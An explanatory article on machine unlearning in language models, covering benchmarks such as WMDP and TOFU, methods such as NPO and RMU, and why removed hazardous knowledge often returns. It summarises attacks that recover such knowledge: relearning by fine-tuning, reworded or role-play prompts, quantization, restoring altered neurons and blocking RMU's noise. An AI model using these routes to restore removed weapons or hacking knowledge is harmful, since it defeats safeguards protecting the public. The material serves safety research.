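# Selectivity and robustness in removing knowledge from language models

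## What do "selective" and "robust" mean when knowledge is removed from a model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or behaviour. Interest in it first grew out of privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of their data, including whatever a model has memorised of it. AI safety researchers later took it up to rid a language model of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

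A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network predicts the next word of a text. During training, an optimisation procedure feeds the network a passage, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right words more probable. Nobody chooses where a fact is stored, and after enough of these shifts a fact about a virus is spread over a great many weights that also encode other facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes knowledge in these models as distributed and entangled, with no identifiable unit that holds a given item, so a developer has no entry to delete. Retraining from scratch without the offending texts would remove the knowledge in principle, but it usually costs too much, so unlearning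 methods adjust the finished weights instead.

Training a model to refuse, the more familiar safeguard, leaves the knowledge in the model, and a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get past the refusal) can bring it out. Successful unlearning would remove the knowledge, so a jailbreak would have nothing to bring out. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as an updated system that retains none of the target knowledge and performs the same as before on unrelated tasks. This description leaves out related tasks. Much of the difficulty lies there, because the biology that a vaccine researcher needs is close to the biology that a weapon-maker needs.

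### Forget sets, retain sets and oracle models

An unlearning method needs texts that specify its target. The forget set is a collection of texts that represent the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge to keep. For the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They trained models on the full collection, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping the others. Here the two sets divide the added training data exactly.

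Dangerous knowledge has no such clear boundary. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that when the aim is to remove a capability, the forget and retain sets are hand-picked examples and need not match any portion of the training data. A sample of virology papers has to represent everything hazardous the model learned about viruses, and the choice of retain set determines which related subjects it directly protects.

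The usual standard for complete removal is an oracle model, one trained from scratch without the target data. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues compare the two models statistically. They measure how strongly the unlearned model favours true answers over false ones on the forget questions, do the same for a model never trained on that data, and test whether the two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. If the test finds no significant difference, the forgetting counts as good. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still scores methods this way.

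Oracles are easy to train in TOFU, where only a short round of extra training has to be repeated. They are usually impractical for a large pretrained model, so Lee and colleagues worked with small networks. One was a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean text, and its oracle was trained only on the English. Matching an oracle's outputs is also weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to copy those outputs almost perfectly still regained the lost ability faster than the oracle acquired it.

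### Three standard methods

Gradient difference trains a model to predict the forget set badly while training it as usual on the retain set. It minimises −L(forget) + L(retain), where L is the ordinary training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The forget term has no lower bound, because a model's predictions can always get worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that raising the loss on the forget set can soon make a model produce gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse, and that adding the retain term did not reliably prevent it.

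Zhang and colleagues' method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps the backward push but weakens it as forgetting proceeds. It multiplies the push from each forget example by W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), where p is the probability the current model gives the unwanted answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant. W starts at 1 and, with β set to 1, falls to about 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀, so examples the model has already forgotten have little further effect on the weights. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's drift from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under plain backward training, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Users of NPO commonly add a retain term.

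Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, activations on forget text move towards a fixed random vector while activations on retain text stay close to those of the original model. Roughly speaking, later layers then receive noise instead of information about a pathogen.

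All three methods balance a forgetting term against a preserving term, but none includes a term for the effects of further training.

### What WMDP and MMLU measure

Most experiments on hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The paper has two versions, one with 4,157 questions and a removal method named CUT, and the other with 3,668 questions and a method named RMU. CUT is closely related to RMU but replaces the random vector with a direction computed from the model, by subtracting the model's activations on a prompt that describes it as an expert from those on a prompt that describes it as a novice.

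WMDP tests weapons knowledge by proxy. Because a public test of that knowledge could teach it, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after removal.

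A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to assist an attack, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since answering separate questions is far easier than combining the answers into a working plan. Li and colleagues add that many biology questions came from open-access papers that the models had probably seen in training, so a right answer may reflect memorised wording. After unlearning, a score near 25%, the level of blind guessing, is equally consistent with a model that has lost the knowledge and one that still has it but no longer shows it.

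Researchers commonly use MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects, to test whether a model has kept the knowledge that should survive. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is typical in measuring forgetting on 1,273 WMDP biology questions and retention on part of MMLU. The average MMLU score is good for detecting general damage but can easily miss damage in one small area, as Li and colleagues' results for CUT on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, show.

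| Questions | Correct before removal (%) | Correct after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 |

The removal lowered the model's MMLU average by a point and a half, but the average alone doesn't reveal that the model lost its knowledge of introductory virology.

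### Selectivity

A removal is more selective the less it harms knowledge that should be kept, especially knowledge closely related to what was removed. By that measure, CUT did well on college biology and badly on virology, partly because Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected biology texts, which were best suited to protecting closely related knowledge, but they found that such texts tended to teach the removed material back, so the method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set.

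Removing knowledge from a model tends to do more damage to knowledge closer to the target. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model forget ten of their invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors less so, and its general world knowledge hardly at all. Li and colleagues saw something similar outside biology. Removing law from Zephyr-7B lowered its score on jurisprudence, which they meant to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics lowered its mathematics score only from 34.6% to 33.5%, though that score was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

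Any of these methods can remove more knowledge by doing more damage, so a comparison is fair only at equal damage. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) therefore sets a disruption budget, stopping each method once the model's predictions on 128 passages of ordinary Wikipedia text differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of more than 0.01. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. This budget probably shares the weakness of the MMLU average, because 128 passages on many subjects will contain little virology.

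### Robustness and the routes back

Robustness is how well a removal withstands an attacker's attempts to recover the target knowledge. The attempts it must withstand depend on what the attacker can access.

An attacker who can only type is limited to prompting attacks, such as jailbreaks, automated searches for odd strings of characters that unlock an answer, and few-shot prompts, which place several worked examples of the forbidden material before the question. CUT resisted the automated search in a small trial. Li and colleagues took one biology and one cybersecurity question that the original Yi-34B model refused to answer. The search broke the original model's refusals in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

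Someone with access to a model's activations can also try to read knowledge from them or alter them. The usual tool for reading them is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to pick the right answer from the activations alone. Probes did only slightly better than chance on the CUT models, but Barez and colleagues list several studies in which researchers extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge by analysing a model's internal mechanisms.

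The last and strongest route is a relearning attack, in which the attacker trains the unlearned model further, often on a small set of related texts. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) defines the attack to include training on the forget set, the retain set or a mixture of the two. CUT had resisted both the automated search and the probes, but fine-tuning still restored the model's cybersecurity scores.

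Any capable network can learn virology from a virology textbook, so if the attacker trains on the facts in the test, a rising score shows only that training works. Sondej and colleagues keep the attacker's texts separate from the test questions, allow ten passes over those texts, and report the best result the attacker reaches at any point. Lee and colleagues run attacks at several learning rates, take the worst case, and compare it with an oracle, a model that never had the knowledge, under the same attacks. A removal is as robust as one can reasonably ask if the edited model relearns no faster than the oracle. Wrecking the model is an easy way to pass such a test, so *Distance Is Not Enough* does not count a model as robust once its general usefulness has collapsed.

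A removal that fails under relearning was probably suppression, a change that stops the model from showing knowledge its weights still hold. Shankar and colleagues rank suppression lowest, a weakening of the internal representations above it, and true forgetting highest. They define true forgetting as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set.

Suppression may be useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can monitor traffic, withdraw the model, or reapply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes a copy and before that copy is deployed. The developer loses these options once the weights are published. Anyone with suitable hardware can then train the model privately for as long as they like, and the developer cannot patch or recall copies already downloaded. Relearning is therefore the most important test for open-weight models, and it matters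 to some extent wherever a company sells fine-tuning access.

### The disputed tradeoff

Researchers disagree about whether a removal can be both selective and robust. The weak claim, that present methods trade one goal for the other, has a good deal of support. Shankar and colleagues find that no method in the families they review achieves true forgetting. Sondej and colleagues likewise judge that no earlier method reliably combines removing the target knowledge, preserving general ability and resisting relearning.

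The strong claim is that any method must trade selectivity against robustness, because the model uses some internal patterns of activity, called shared representations, for both target and retained material. If an edit spares a shared pattern, the target knowledge can be recovered through it, and if the edit destroys the pattern, it also damages the retained material. Maini and colleagues lean towards this claim when they describe the loss of usefulness on their larger forget sets as intrinsic. Sondej and colleagues reject it, calling the impasse methodological and presenting their own method as evidence that robust forgetting is achievable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery after relearning with MMLU scores preserved, though an average score can be preserved even if the model has lost its knowledge of virology.

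Another failed method supports the weak claim but adds little to the strong one, since the next method might work. A single clear success would refute the strong claim. An improvement over earlier methods would not be enough, because it can push out the Pareto frontier, the set of results in which one goal cannot improve without some loss on the other, and still leave a tradeoff.

The strong claim also has to be more exact because of the oracle model, a network that lacks the target knowledge without having been edited. If an oracle keeps its general virology, then knowledge can be narrowly and lastingly absent from a network, and the strong claim has to be about editing finished weights with acceptable trade-offs. Experiments with filtered training data provide evidence on whether an oracle keeps this general knowledge.

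Answers to three questions would help decide between the claims. When removed knowledge returns after a little training, was it still in the weights, or did the model quickly rebuild it from related knowledge it had kept? Does the model represent hazardous facts differently enough from related harmless ones that an edit could remove only the hazardous facts? And under the same limit on disruption, measured on closely related knowledge as well as general text, can an edited model resist relearning for as long as an oracle does?

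## Why does narrowly removed knowledge usually come back?

Researchers often find that an unlearned model still has the knowledge in its weights. The edit has stopped the model from using that knowledge in its answers, and a little further training, or sometimes just rewording the prompt, lets the model use it again.

The standard training objectives make this result likely. Gradient difference and NPO depend on the words a model predicts, and RMU depends on its activations at one layer. None of them penalises the model for facts that remain encoded elsewhere in the network. The retain term penalises changes in how the model processes other text, and erasing a fact from weights that also encode other facts would probably cause large changes of this kind. Training moves in small steps from the original weights, so it will tend to reach a change that hides the facts before one that erases them.

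Such a change is easy to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven papers to support its statement that current unlearning fails against a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. By 2024, researchers had found that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on ten examples from unrelated subjects restored most of the hazardous knowledge measured by WMDP. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so nearly all of the restored knowledge must have still been in the weights.

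### Shone and Dunlap's 23 models

In November 2026 Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, of the Anthropic Fellows research programme, published a study of such hidden knowledge on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. According to the news outlet Infobae, they tested 23 publicly released versions of unlearned models on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-cyber. On the standard test the models seemed to have lost the knowledge, as their accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance had held up. They had first learned it in pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text.

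The standard test usually records which lettered option a model picks. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

The wording of an answer can give it away, so the four options often aren't equally plausible. The questions that the original model got right will include some that it got right from such clues. A model that knew nothing about the subject would therefore probably rank the correct answer first on more than the quarter of these questions expected by chance, and the 14 models should be judged against that higher rate. The measure could also miss knowledge in the other nine, since a model may hold a fact in a form that doesn't affect its answer probabilities. According to Infobae, the study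 did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

The evidence from inside the models is stronger. A neuron is a small unit within a layer that responds to a pattern in the activations and adds another pattern to them. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons and that the recovery was partial.

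Restoring a few dozen neurons, roughly one in ten thousand, brought back answers on many separate points of cybersecurity, and it is hard to believe that so few neurons held all of those facts. It is much more likely that the altered neurons had been blocking knowledge held elsewhere in the network.

### Noise that the topic switches on

According to Infobae's account of the study, the methods that scored best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. After unlearning, certain neurons responded to cybersecurity text 20 to 100 times more strongly than before, while their response to other text stayed weak. Their activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer but did not remove the knowledge.

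Training on RMU's objective can produce such a response. It reduces two squared distances, ‖a′ − c·u‖² on forget text and ‖a′ − a‖² on retain text, where a and a′ are the original and edited models' activations at the chosen layer, u is the fixed random direction, and c is a large number. A network can satisfy both terms by detecting text that resembles the forget set and adding a large random vector whenever such text appears. Neither term requires changing the weights that store the facts.

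Zephyr-7B behaves in much this way after RMU:

1. A hazardous question enters the model, and the early layers process it much as they did before the edit.
2. At the start of the eighth layer, the activations suddenly become much larger and stop resembling those of the original model.
3. The remaining layers, which RMU leaves unedited, receive mostly noise.
4. The model prints disconnected words or blank lines.

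The original model gave a sensible explanation of Thumb mode, a compact instruction format for ARM processors, but the edited model gave fragments. When researchers prevented the edited model from adding anything in the noise direction, it explained Thumb mode again. This change involved no retraining on hazardous material, and it recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU on WMDP biology and about 45% of that lost on cybersecurity.

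RMU did more than add noise, because with the noise gone, Zephyr-7B wrote fluently but still got some things wrong, including a question about antiviral resistance that the original model had answered correctly. One possible explanation is that RMU converts useful neurons into sources of noise. A neuron that once helped to answer hazardous questions would still respond to them, but it would no longer help, even with the noise blocked. The researchers' first attempt to check this explanation was inconclusive. If it is right, RMU does remove some knowledge, though more than half of the loss in biology was only interference.

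This kind of noise probably also explains why linear probes did poorly on the CUT models. A probe reads activations, so if the edit has filled them with noise, the probe will find little even when later layers still hold the facts. Near-chance probe results are therefore weak evidence of removal when a method works by scrambling activations.

A response to a whole subject is also less selective than it looks. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 WMDP-cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that experiment initially answered 58% of the questions correctly. If an edit removed only dangerous knowledge, the model should still get about 58% of the harmless questions right and guess on the others, for a score of (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or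 about 30%. On the full set of 1,987 questions, a five-point gap is too large to be due to chance. An edit that lowers such a model's score to 25% has therefore probably blocked harmless computing knowledge as well, even though many comparisons would treat the lower score as better.

### Answers computed and then suppressed

Shone and Dunlap found a different pattern in models edited with gradient ascent (training a model to predict the forget set badly), NPO, its simplified variant SimNPO, and TAR (training a model against simulated attempts to restore the removed knowledge). According to Infobae, these models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the output.

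In an ordinary model, the early layers build a representation of the question, the middle layers add relevant information, and the last layers turn the result into probabilities for the next word. In these edited models, the middle layers still appear to arrive at the correct answer, but the last layers then lower its probability, so a test that checks only the output records a wrong answer.

Training can satisfy an output-based objective by changing only the layers close to the output. NPO's gradient also shrinks as the unwanted answer becomes less probable, so once the last layers have made the answer unlikely, training does little to change the middle layers that still compute it. Lee and colleagues' experiment with a copied oracle suggests that even a perfect match at the output can leave hidden knowledge in the model.

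Infobae reports that these edits had effects beyond their target, damaging the models' handling of both cybersecurity text and other text. An edit can therefore be both unselective and shallow, so the damage it does is a poor guide to how thoroughly it removes knowledge.

Late suppression seems similar to refusal training, and *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests whether the two are the same. It looks for a refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that makes a model decline, in models that had unlearned WMDP biology through six methods. Only one model, edited with a variant of RMU, had a clean one. Removing that pattern cut the model's refusals from 98% to zero but did not restore its knowledge of biology. The edit had therefore done something besides teaching this model to refuse, though the result doesn't show whether the same is true of the other models.

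### Recovering facts that were not in the training

The training in a relearning experiment may teach the model the material again. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which can make a successful removal look like a failed one.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids most of the problem. They split the removed facts into two groups, trained the unlearned model on one group, and tested it on the other. They chose the facts so that nobody could guess those in the test group from those in the training group.

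Suppose a developer removes the birthdays of a thousand unrelated people from a model. An attacker then trains the model on 800 of them and asks it for the other 200. The 800 dates contain no information about the 200, so a model that had lost them could only guess. If it gets most of them right, the information must have still been in its weights. This inference would fail if the facts overlapped. A model that relearns that a virus attacks the lungs can work out that it causes breathing trouble, so a correct answer about the breathing trouble wouldn't show whether the weights had held that fact before the retraining.

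In their post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Deeb and Roger report testing techniques including gradient difference, RMU, and training on a text written for every wrong answer to each question. They applied these techniques to plain texts that contained all the facts to be removed, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. This is closer to real use, because a developer who removes hazardous knowledge won't know how someone will later ask for it. Three of their four datasets covered knowledge the model already had from pretraining, and for the fourth they had to teach the model the facts by fine-tuning before removing them.

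For the pretraining knowledge, training on the accessible facts restored accuracy on the independent ones to 88% of its level before unlearning. That percentage includes lucky guesses. If a model first scored 60% on four-choice questions, for example, it would recover to about 53%. Guessing alone would give 25%, or 42% of the earlier level, which is far too low to explain the recovery.

Deeb and Roger's result shows that the edit had not removed the facts, because the model recovered them after training that never supplied them. This makes the result harder to dismiss than an ordinary relearning attack. It does not show how the training revived the facts. The model may have relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions on the subject, or the training may have undone a block that covered all the facts together.

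### One block for many facts

This spread from some facts to others may occur because the edit installs an inhibitor, a mechanism that lowers the model's use of certain knowledge when the context resembles the forget set. One inhibitor that covers all the facts takes less work than a separate change for each. But because the same inhibitor suppresses all of them, training on a few of the removed facts weakens it, and the rest come back too.

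Layered unlearning, a method designed around this hypothesis, divides the forget set into groups and removes them in stages. At each stage, the model unlearns the groups reached so far, while training preserves its knowledge of the remaining groups. A single inhibitor for the whole subject can't do this, because it would also block the groups the model still has to keep. Each stage should therefore produce a somewhat different inhibitor. If the hypothesis is right, relearning one group should bring back fewer facts from the others. Experiments on small synthetic tasks and on language models found more resistance to relearning. This result supports the idea of a shared inhibitor, though the extra rounds of training could also have caused the added resistance.

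The hypothesis would also explain benign relearning, in which removed knowledge returns after training on harmless texts that don't contain it. Researchers had usually attributed this to shared subject matter, so that training on harmless biology would restore knowledge of dangerous biology. Experiments published in 2026 found that sentence structure mattered more. Harmless texts written in the same form as the forget set's questions restored the knowledge even when they were about a different subject, because they produced activations similar to those the questions produced and changed the weights in similar directions.

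If an inhibitor has formed around questions with a certain structure, training on new questions with the same structure will change the weights that make up the inhibitor, whatever the questions are about. In the 2026 experiments, rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning reduced benign relearning. A developer could do the same with little extra work. This would make the inhibitor less dependent on one kind of sentence, but it would not by itself show that the facts had been removed.

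### What a change of wording can recover

An inhibitor tied to the form of the forget set should also fail when the form of the question changes. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested how far prompts alone could recover removed facts. Microsoft Research presented the findings in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026.

Their experiments concern facts inserted by fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the TOFU authors, used each of four methods to remove what it had learned about two of them, and then attacked the resulting models. A second language model wrote eight kinds of prompts for each of the 40 questions about those two authors, and rewrote the prompts that failed. Some prompts gave the model a role to play, some claimed special authority, and others presented the question as multiple choice or as an unfinished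 passage. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and an attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.2.

The table shows the attack results alongside Forget Quality, TOFU's statistical score for how closely a model matches an oracle (higher is closer). AltPO is related to NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers.

| Method | Forget Quality | Average attack success (%) | Least successful kind of prompt (%) | Most successful kind of prompt (%) |
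|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

The same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the unprotected model, so unlearning had blocked surprisingly little. Part of the contrast with Forget Quality comes from the measure itself, because a statistical comparison with just 40 questions will detect only large differences between a model and an oracle.

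The success rates probably overestimate what the models remembered. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten replies, and the automatic judge agreed with the person on seven. In two of the other three, the model had given a plausible but false answer that the judge counted as a leak. Some facts are also easy to guess. The paper's example of a complete recovery is the birthplace of an invented author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The correct answer is Kuwait City, which a model that had never heard of him might well guess. The baseline of 87.5% comes from a model that had learned about the invented authors, so it can't show how often an ignorant model would pass. Running the attacks on an oracle would measure that.

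Plain questions in other languages recovered much less than persistent, varied prompting in English did. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. They caution against comparing this rate directly with the results of the English attacks, because here they measured leaks by how many words a reply shared with a reference answer. This measure may also miss correct answers in other scripts, and no reply in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as a leak.

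Results for pretraining knowledge are more mixed. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tests eight methods on WMDP biology by rewording questions and by placing irrelevant Hindi text before them. Models edited with RMU and TAR withstood these prompts, but a model edited with ELM did not. RMU was therefore among the best methods here, although it did worst of the four in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. The type of target may explain the difference. Text about pathogens is easy to tell from ordinary text, which gives RMU's noise a clear trigger. Two invented authors look much like the 198 that the model has to keep, so an edit that depends on recognising the subject has few differences to use.

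Researchers have also found retained knowledge by looking inside models treated with RMU and TAR. Resistance to prompting shows that an inhibitor responds to a wide range of inputs, but the model may still have the knowledge that the inhibitor blocks. Someone who can change the weights doesn't need a clever prompt to recover that knowledge.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports the same dependence on wording and tries to reduce it. For the methods it compared, more of the removed knowledge came back as prompts moved further from the usual test format, from paraphrases and other templates to jailbreaks. The paper's own method, which edits only selected layers, leaked the least under attack and kept the most general ability. These tests didn't change the weights, so they can't show how well the method would resist relearning.

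### From shallow edits to a general rule

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", collects several other ways in which supposedly lost knowledge has come back. These include changing a model's activations directly and quantizing its weights, which means rounding them to lower precision, a routine way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. Quantization involves no new text, so if it brings a fact back, the edit must have consisted of changes small enough for rounding to erase.

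Feng and colleagues' objection still applies to many published relearning results, particularly those where the attacker trained on the same facts that appeared in the test. It applies much less to Deeb and Roger's results, which used independent facts, and not at all to quantization, the restored neurons or the blocked noise, because those methods taught the models nothing. Feng and colleagues also found that results vary considerably between tasks. The difference between RMU's results on TOFU and on WMDP supports this finding, so recovery rates for inserted facts may not hold for hazardous knowledge that a model absorbed in pretraining.

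It is harder to say why the tested edits were shallow. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that it is partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, the table that turns each word or piece of a word into the list of numbers the rest of the network uses. If knowledge attached to a name survives there, later training can build on it. An edit that also removes the knowledge from the embedding layer might therefore succeed where earlier ones failed.

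Some researchers suspect that the way models organise knowledge makes it hard to remove. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap think a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set did not list. They also think that a technique that did erase dangerous information might do badly on current tests, because that information may be connected with other subjects inside the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* similarly argues that models are not organised in a way that suits precise removal. These conjectures are reasonable, but the experiments don't establish them. Inc. Russia notes that Shone and Dunlap's results apply to the models and methods they studied and do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

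The recovered knowledge shows that the tested edits were shallow, but this doesn't mean every narrow edit must be. Most of these edits had objectives that could be met by hiding knowledge, so training hid it, which was easier than removing it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, report lasting removal from an edit that avoids common representations and targets only those specific to the unwanted facts. Showing that no such edit can work would require evidence that hazardous facts have no representation separate enough to target.

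## When do shared representations force a tradeoff?

The claim that any method must trade selectivity against robustness is based on networks using the same internal patterns for the knowledge being removed and the knowledge being kept. Erasing a shared pattern harms the retained knowledge, but leaving it in place can help an attacker recover what was removed. If the claim is right, no better method could avoid the tradeoff, because the network's shared patterns cause it.

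Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example of such reuse from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its neurons makes the word "John" more likely both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Silencing this neuron to remove a fact about hacking tools would probably also weaken the model's answer about the Bible.

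Instead of silencing the neuron, a developer could try to change its incoming weights, which determine which prompts activate it, so that it stops responding to password-cracking prompts but responds to the Gospel prompt as before. Shared representations therefore force a tradeoff only if the model has nothing specific to the target knowledge that an edit could change instead, or so little that changing it would not remove the knowledge.

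### A two-direction example

A hypothetical example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose an edit can move a model's weights in only two directions, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. The model relies heavily on one direction, the shared one, for material it should keep, and uses the other, the specific one, mainly for the target knowledge. An edit Δ = (Δ₁, Δ₂) moves the weights by Δ₁ along the shared direction and Δ₂ along the specific one.

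The developer wants to raise the forget loss, the model's error on the forget set. The gradient of this loss is g = (3, 1), so moving one unit raises it by 3 in the shared direction and by 1 in the specific direction. A change Δ harms retained behaviour by ΔᵀHΔ, where H = diag(100, 1), so the harm is 100Δ₁² + Δ₂². The disruption budget limits this harm to 1.

The best edit follows H⁻¹g = (0.03, 1), which divides each component of the gradient by the harm done by moving in that direction. Scaled to the budget, this edit is about (0.029, 0.958), and it raises the forget loss by 1.04. The gradient g is the steepest direction for raising the forget loss, but the largest edit along it within the budget is about (0.100, 0.033). That edit uses nearly the whole budget on the shared direction and raises the forget loss by only 0.33, about a third as much for the same harm.

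Now an attacker trains the model on related texts that restore the shared direction but not the specific one. The attack undoes 90% of the edit along g and about 8% of the edit along H⁻¹g, leaving gains of 0.03 and 0.96 respectively. Here the edit that causes more forgetting for the same harm is also more robust, so the developer doesn't have to choose between selectivity and robustness.

With g = (3, 0), the developer has no such option. All forgetting now runs through the shared direction. The best edit gains 0.30, the attacker undoes all of it, and matching the earlier gain of 1.04 would take 12 times the permitted harm. The tradeoff cannot be avoided. Between these extremes it grows gradually:

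| Forget gradient g | Gain from the best edit | Share the attacker undoes | Gain left after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.04 | 8% | 0.96 |
| (3, 0.3) | 0.42 | 50% | 0.21 |
| (3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 90% | 0.03 |
| (3, 0) | 0.30 | 100% | 0 |

Even when the specific part of the gradient is only a tenth as large as the shared part, half of the forgetting remains, because moving in the specific direction damages other knowledge much less.

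The outcome also depends on what the developer counts as harm. Suppose the target is weapons-relevant virology and the retain set contains only general text. Ordinary virology may depend heavily on the direction that looked specific to the target, in which case adding it to the retain set would change H to diag(100, 50). The edit that seemed best would then do 46 times the permitted harm. Something like this may have happened when CUT destroyed Zephyr-7B's knowledge of introductory virology. Correcting H brings back the tradeoff without any change to the network. The best edit now gains only 0.33, and the attacker undoes 82% of it.

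### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any number of directions. The developer wants the largest gain gᵀΔ that keeps the harm ΔᵀHΔ within a budget c. At the best edit, moving a little further in one direction and a little less in another can't raise the gain without raising the harm. This happens when g is proportional to HΔ. Solving for Δ and scaling the result to the budget gives

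Δ* = √c · H⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g),

with a gain of √(c · gᵀH⁻¹g).

If H is diagonal with entries hᵢ, then gᵀH⁻¹g is the sum of gᵢ²/hᵢ over all directions, and each term is proportional to that direction's share of the forgetting. Let R be the sum of the terms for directions that an attack does not restore. An edit whose harm is at most c can keep a gain of at most √(cR) after the attack, so a lasting gain of F requires harm of at least F²/R. A small R therefore forces a tradeoff. In the example, R is 1 when g = (3, 1) and falls to 0.02 when virology counts towards the harm. When g = (3, 0), R is zero, and no edit produces lasting forgetting, however much harm is allowed.

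McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, derive the same best direction for language models. They measure harm as the average KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on the retain set. For small edits this is about ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, records how strongly small changes to the weights alter those predictions. For a model with seven billion weights, G would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute, so McKinney and colleagues use a compact approximation. An earlier method kept only the diagonal entries and so ignored how changes to different weights interact, a serious omission here because a shared direction usually combines many weights.

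G is often close to singular, so moving the weights in some directions appears to do almost no harm on the retain set. The formula would divide by these near-zero values and produce enormous steps, so McKinney and colleagues add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry, which limits how far the weights can move. These directions may make a selective edit possible, but some of them may look harmless only because no text in the retain set uses them. Treating those directions as safe can do serious damage, as the virology case above shows.

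The K-FADE method takes only a few of these steps. On WMDP and TOFU, it lowered the probability of unwanted answers while changing retained behaviour less than earlier methods did. It also generally caused less change on a set of instructions not used to estimate G, so the estimate of harm seems to carry over to at least some new text. Fine-tuning still weakened the removal. The formula doesn't guard against this, because it maximizes forgetting for a given harm without accounting for what an attacker can restore. In the two-direction example, an attacker whose texts restored the specific direction would undo 92% of the best edit.

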